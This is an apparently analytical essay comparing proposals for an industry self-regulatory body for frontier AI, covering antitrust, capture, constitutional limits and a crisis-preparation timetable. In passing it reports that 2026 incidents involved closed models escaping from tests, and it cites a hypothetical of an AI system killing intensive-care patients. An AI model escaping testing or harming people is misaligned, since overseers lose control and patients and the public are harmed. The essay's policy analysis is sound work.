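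Within days, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan inside the government. According to its story in Claims Journal, the White House chief of staff was reviewing the plan, President Trump had not yet seen it, and much of it was still undecided.

| | Thomas, July version | Google's FARO | Hassabis's standards body | Plan reported under Bessent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
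| Membership | Compulsory for developers of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations; foreign firms must comply but cannot vote | Developers of the most advanced models | Voluntary at first, later a condition of distributing a model in the United States | Not reported |
| Funding | Levy on sellers of computing power | Industry | Leading AI companies | Unclear |
| Testing | Required before deployment, including for models used only inside a company | Sets standards and oversees independent audits before release | Does its own tests, with about 30 days for them before release | Unclear |
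| Sanctions | Extra tests and monitoring from the SRO; suspensions and large fines from the government | Little detail | Little detail, though a compulsory system could keep a model off the US market | Not reported |
| Government oversight | An agency built around CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center | A federal agency | Federal government | The SEC |
| Open weights | Government keeps a register of approved models, and companies may deploy only those | Rules should reach foreign models | Open-source developers represented on the board | Not reported |

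The plans differ in how much they would make mandatory. Walker (2026), Google's summary of its paper, describes FARO's audits as voluntary. Yoshua Bengio told Fortune that he understood the practical case for starting this way but wanted "a clear and precise roadmap" to mandatory rules.

Thomas has the most developed answer to NERC's slowness. Under his proposal, the supervising agency could ask the SRO for a rule on a particular subject by a deadline. If the response was inadequate, the agency could write the rule itself, which FERC cannot do. Thomas also argues that only a private body could pay AI engineers' salaries, which he thinks are roughly $1 million a year.

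Thomas would have the government write the rules for open-weight models, with no role for the SRO. This is wise, because otherwise the developers of closed models would be regulating their cheaper competitors. But his register binds companies that deploy a model for business. A criminal who downloads a model at home would never consult the register, so it would do little to prevent the misuse disasters that matter most here.

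### What became of the proposals

None of these proposals had become law by December 5, 2026. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) says the plan for a body with federal oversight stalled in September because a draft executive order did not win enough support within the administration. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information, attributes the delay to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves first.

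OpenAI confirmed on September 15 that it was already working with Anthropic and Google to create a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies hoped to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight. Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

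SAFA would set norms for testing models and reporting incidents, and it would certify auditors. According to the Chinese summary, SAFA's planners disagreed about whether it should run tests itself or leave them to CAISI, whose resources some of them considered inadequate. CAISI's director had also resigned in July after about three months. Meta and many open-source developers were not expected to be in the first round of evaluations, though SAFA's standards might cover them later if their models became capable enough.

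SAFA had apparently not opened by early December. If it opens on these terms, it will have no statutory basis, like INPO, the nuclear industry's inspectorate. But INPO had every reactor operator as a member and operated alongside a powerful federal regulator.

On December 1 the Long-Term Stock Exchange took another route by asking the SEC to approve AI safety standards. The standards would require annual independent examinations and public reports on companies' safeguards, according to Traders Magazine's *Long-Term Stock Exchange Files Proposed AI Safety Standards With The SEC* (2026). This needs no new law because American stock exchanges are already self-regulatory organizations under the SEC. But companies can usually choose where to list their shares, so one that dislikes the standards can list elsewhere.

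### What can be ready without a new law

Much of the work does not require Congress.

- **Tests.** Companies and government testers can agree on what a dangerous result looks like before anybody needs one. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, warn that no settled science of testing frontier models exists yet, which is a reason to start early. They also want developers to promise access for several years at a time, because companies now grant it one release at a time.
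- **Auditors.** An industry body can train and accredit them, as the Center for Offshore Safety does for oil companies. The White House Accord has already created some demand for auditors.
- **Incident investigation.** Developers can sign contracts that give investigators immediate access to records after an attack. For attacks with open-weight models, they would also need an arrangement with the police to examine the attacker's computer.
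- **Membership contracts.** Companies can agree to accept inspections and pay fines, as some western utilities did after the blackouts of 1996.
- **Bill text.** Supporters can settle the wording, publish it, and let opponents find the mistakes.

Thomas thinks the president could go further under existing law. The Defense Production Act lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between companies and protect them from antitrust suits. The government could also refuse to buy AI from companies that ignore approved standards.

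Without a statute, a private body can bind only the companies that sign a contract with it. It has no general power to stop a non-member from publishing weights or to demand its internal documents. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes rewarding companies that join with protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models, but a private body cannot offer that protection without a statute either. The protection would also be hard to defend after a misuse disaster, because the victims could not sue the company.

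Rules are hard to enforce against foreign developers even with a statute. China kept the PCAOB's inspectors out for years and gave them full access in 2022, after Congress threatened to remove Chinese companies from American stock exchanges. A Chinese developer that gives its model weights away may have nothing comparable to lose.

### The antitrust risk

An agreement among competitors to withhold a product can be illegal even if their reasons are good. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and customers who sue successfully can collect three times their losses. In 1978 the Supreme Court decided a case about a professional association of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court refused to accept safety as a justification for suppressing competition.

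AI developers can reduce their legal risk by agreeing only on how to test a model and letting each company decide what to do with the result. Solving the collective-action problem, however, would take a promise that nobody will release a model above a certain score. That promise is much riskier legally because it directly limits what customers can buy.

An agreement against publishing weights would be even riskier if the companies making it sold access to closed models, because they would be excluding a cheaper rival product. Makers of steel electrical conduit did something similar in the 1980s, when they packed a standards meeting with new members to keep plastic conduit out of an influential electrical code. In 1988 the Supreme Court upheld a verdict against one of them.

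Even sharing safety information may create legal risk, which is why Ball wants a third party to handle it. Congress could remove most of the legal uncertainty by exempting safety rules that a government agency has approved. The exemption should be narrow, because otherwise companies will claim that many of their commercial decisions concern safety.

### Capture

Industry funding gives a regulator a reason to be lenient, and FINRA's record supports this worry. Kahn reports that a former head of enforcement thought FINRA's fines were so low that some large brokerages found it cheaper to pay them than to comply. An economic consulting firm found at least 13 brokerages that appeared to deserve FINRA's warning label for risky firms, but FINRA gave the label to none in the first year.

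Nguyen and colleagues make a more alarming comparison with credit-rating agencies, which were paid by the companies whose securities they rated before the 2008 financial crisis. Nguyen's group would let companies pay for shared testing equipment but not for writing standards. Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* raises the subtler problem that a company designing its own regulator also helps decide which harms the regulator will consider.

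Thomas's remedy is a board on which independent members outnumber industry members. When he wrote, FINRA's board had 12 public members and 10 from the industry. But in November, the small news site Bureaucracy Times reported in *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules Imposed After 1996 SEC Enforcement* (2026) that FINRA had asked the SEC to let industry representatives have the majority. If the report is right, the request is the sort of gradual weakening Coffee expected.

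The PCAOB had a serious scandal despite its limit on accountants and its separate funding, which look like better protection. KPMG, one of the largest audit firms, hired people from the PCAOB and obtained confidential lists of the audits the regulator planned to inspect. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019, partly for this. An AI regulator that borrows staff from developers would face the same danger, and a leaked test would help a company more than a leaked inspection list because the company could train its model to pass.

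Companies lobby government agencies too, so an agency isn't the obvious alternative. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader…*, would give self-regulatory organizations a narrow role under public oversight. That fits the record better than abolishing them or relying on them alone.

### A weak body in place of a law

Companies could also create a body to avoid regulation. Offshore drillers kept their safety standard voluntary for 17 years, and the chemical industry's Responsible Care program had no penalties for most of its first 15 years. SAFA may be suspected of the same motive because its founders went ahead without oversight after the government's plan stalled. One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum reportedly said that companies and policymakers sometimes set up organizations mainly to respond to public concern.

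NERC is the counterexample, since its own leaders asked Congress to make its rules mandatory. SAFA's founders initially wanted federal oversight, which counts in their favor. They could show that they still do by publishing a bill to put SAFA under a government agency and lobbying for it even when no incident is in the news. They could also make the membership contracts expire after two or three years, so that everyone has to defend the voluntary arrangement again.

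### Preparing for the wrong disaster

A body built in 2026 would naturally focus on the incidents of 2026, which involved closed models escaping from tests. The next disaster may involve an open-weight model from a company that never joined. Britain made a similar mistake in planning for pandemics. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) notes that influenza topped the British government's list of risks for over a decade, but the government's plans did not anticipate a virus that people could spread without symptoms.

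One proposal is to plan around what a government must be able to do, and to worry less about which crisis is most likely. Planners first write scenarios that differ systematically, for example in whether the harm is intentional. For each capability, such as shutting down a deployed model, they then ask whether it would apply in each scenario, whether officials could use it in time, and whether anything could replace it. Finally, they pick the capabilities that suit their strategy, such as those that help in many scenarios without doing much damage.

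In a pilot, the researchers rated 13 of 65 capabilities and judged that governments could not use most of them in time without preparation. Hacking and biological attacks were partial exceptions because existing institutions could do some of the work. The ability to mobilize institutions and act jointly with other countries ranked high under nearly every strategy. At most two people rated each capability, so the ranking is only illustrative. The basic advice is still good because investigators and emergency contacts are useful after almost any attack, while a detailed rule about one kind of model may not be.

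*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) suggests a related tool, a registry where developers, cloud companies and agencies file plans for how they would respond to particular events. A public authority would run the registry and check the plans for gaps and overlaps. The check could reveal, for instance, that every agency expects another to call the hosting sites after an attack with a downloaded model.

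### How much power can a private body have?

American courts let private bodies help regulate as long as a government agency has the final say. An essay from the Cato Institute explains that this is awkward for a self-regulatory organization (SRO) meant to move fast, because courts may strike the system down if the agency supervises too little, but close supervision brings the delays the SRO was supposed to avoid. In the 1930s the SEC's chairman wanted the stock exchanges to lead while the government kept its shotgun "behind the door." By 1975 Congress had given the SEC much more control.

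Blocking a model would be legally riskier than publishing a test. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA*, a federal appeals court found that FINRA probably could not expel a brokerage before the SEC had reviewed the decision, because expulsion could put the firm out of business. An AI body that kept a company's main product off the market would presumably face the same objection. Cato would leave such decisions to the government and split the technical work among several private bodies, each under an agency that knows the subject.

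Morgan (2026), in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, goes further and argues that FINRA itself is unconstitutional because its staff enforce federal law without being appointed as the Constitution requires for federal officers. Morgan works for a group that is making this argument in court, and FINRA was still operating when he wrote, so his claim is not settled law.

The objection does expose a tension in Thomas's design. He notes that the president can now dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will, and he relies on the SRO's private board to keep politics out. But the more power the board has, the more likely a court is to treat its members as government officers whom the president must be able to control. That happened to the PCAOB's members, even though the PCAOB is legally a private corporation. It would be safer to have the private body run the tests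 and inspections, and give an agency a short deadline to decide whether to block a model's release.

One of the better arguments for preparing early is that it gives lawmakers time to work out how much control a government agency needs over the enforcement body's rules. When an appeals court struck down the law behind the national horse-racing regulator in November 2022, Congress took only a few weeks to give the supervising agency more control over the regulator's rules. Congress may act more slowly if an AI company with billions of dollars at stake brings the case.

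### The case against waiting for a disaster

In *The myth of AI “warning shots” as cavalry*, Elmore (2025) rejects as a fantasy the assumption behind everything so far, that a disaster will eventually make people take the dangers of AI seriously. She objects both to hoping for deaths and to expecting them to persuade anyone. Elmore founded PauseAI US, which campaigns to pause the development of advanced AI.

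She imagines an AI system that kills several thousand intensive-care patients. Hospitals report the deaths one at a time, and early stories blame a power failure or a faulty software update. Families suspect murder. By the time investigators establish the cause, most people have settled on another explanation or lost interest. She thinks an event persuades people only if they already understand what it would mean and what should happen next.

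A comment below her essay quotes the writer Gwern as saying that a warning is easy to dismiss when it does no harm. One person sees a near disaster where another sees a minor bug that the company has fixed. Reactions to the Hugging Face break-in divided roughly this way.

Elmore makes a good argument against complacency, and the record largely supports it. The warnings about stuck valves before Three Mile Island changed nothing, and the Oklahoma City bombing has still not led to an enforceable rule on fertilizer. But she probably underrates how much a clear, shocking event can do when it needs little explanation, as with the poisoned medicine of 1937.

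California, New York, Illinois and the European Union all passed AI laws without a disaster, so Coffee's claim that reform needs a crisis is also too strong for AI. These laws are weaker than a release standard, but they show that a campaign can achieve something without a crisis. People who build tests and draft bills should therefore try to get both adopted now.

### An estimated timetable

The dated cases allow a rough guess at how much time preparation would save. Suppose somebody uses an American open-weight model in a biological attack, investigators establish the model's role, and Congress is willing to act. In one scenario, a body like SAFA already has tested standards and trained examiners, and its supporters have agreed on a bill, while in the other, that work begins after the attack.

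The 1938 drug law passed about eight months after the first reports of deaths, and Sarbanes–Oxley passed about eight months after Enron's bankruptcy. The estimate uses eight months for the prepared version and twelve for the unprepared one, because WorldCom's collapse sped Congress up in 2002 and a second shock might not follow an AI disaster.

The time between a law's passage and its enforcement has varied widely. The FDA could enforce its new clause at once, while NERC's standards took 22 months. A prepared AI body might take six months, though that is a guess. An unprepared one would need about nine months to open, as the PCAOB did, and then perhaps eleven more to get its first standards approved, the time FERC took to review NERC's.

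| Months after the attack | With a prepared body (estimate) | Without one (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The government issues emergency orders to particular companies, and investigators use their existing access to members' records | The government issues similar orders, and officials negotiate for access |
| 3 | Investigators publish first findings, and the body tightens its tests for members | Companies publish their own accounts, and several bills compete |
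| 8 | Congress passes the agreed bill | Committees are still settling the text |
| 12 | The supervising agency reviews the standards | Congress passes a law |
| 14 | The release standard becomes enforceable | Officials look for board members and staff |
| 21 | Examiners check compliance, and the body revises its first tests | The new body opens |
| 32 | The body has more than a year's experience of enforcement | The release standard becomes enforceable |

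On these assumptions, preparation saves 18 months, during which developers would probably publish several more generations of open-weight models. Having a bill ready saves only four of those months. Having standards and people who can apply them saves the other fourteen, so a group with limited money should probably spend more of it on tests and examiners than on drafting bills.

The estimate depends on the law passing quickly, and an unrelated dispute can delay even a finished bill. The grid law took 24 months to pass, 16 months longer than the time allowed in the estimate for a prepared country. The same delay would push the first enforceable standard from month 14 to month 30, only two months earlier than in a country that had prepared nothing but whose law passed Congress on time.
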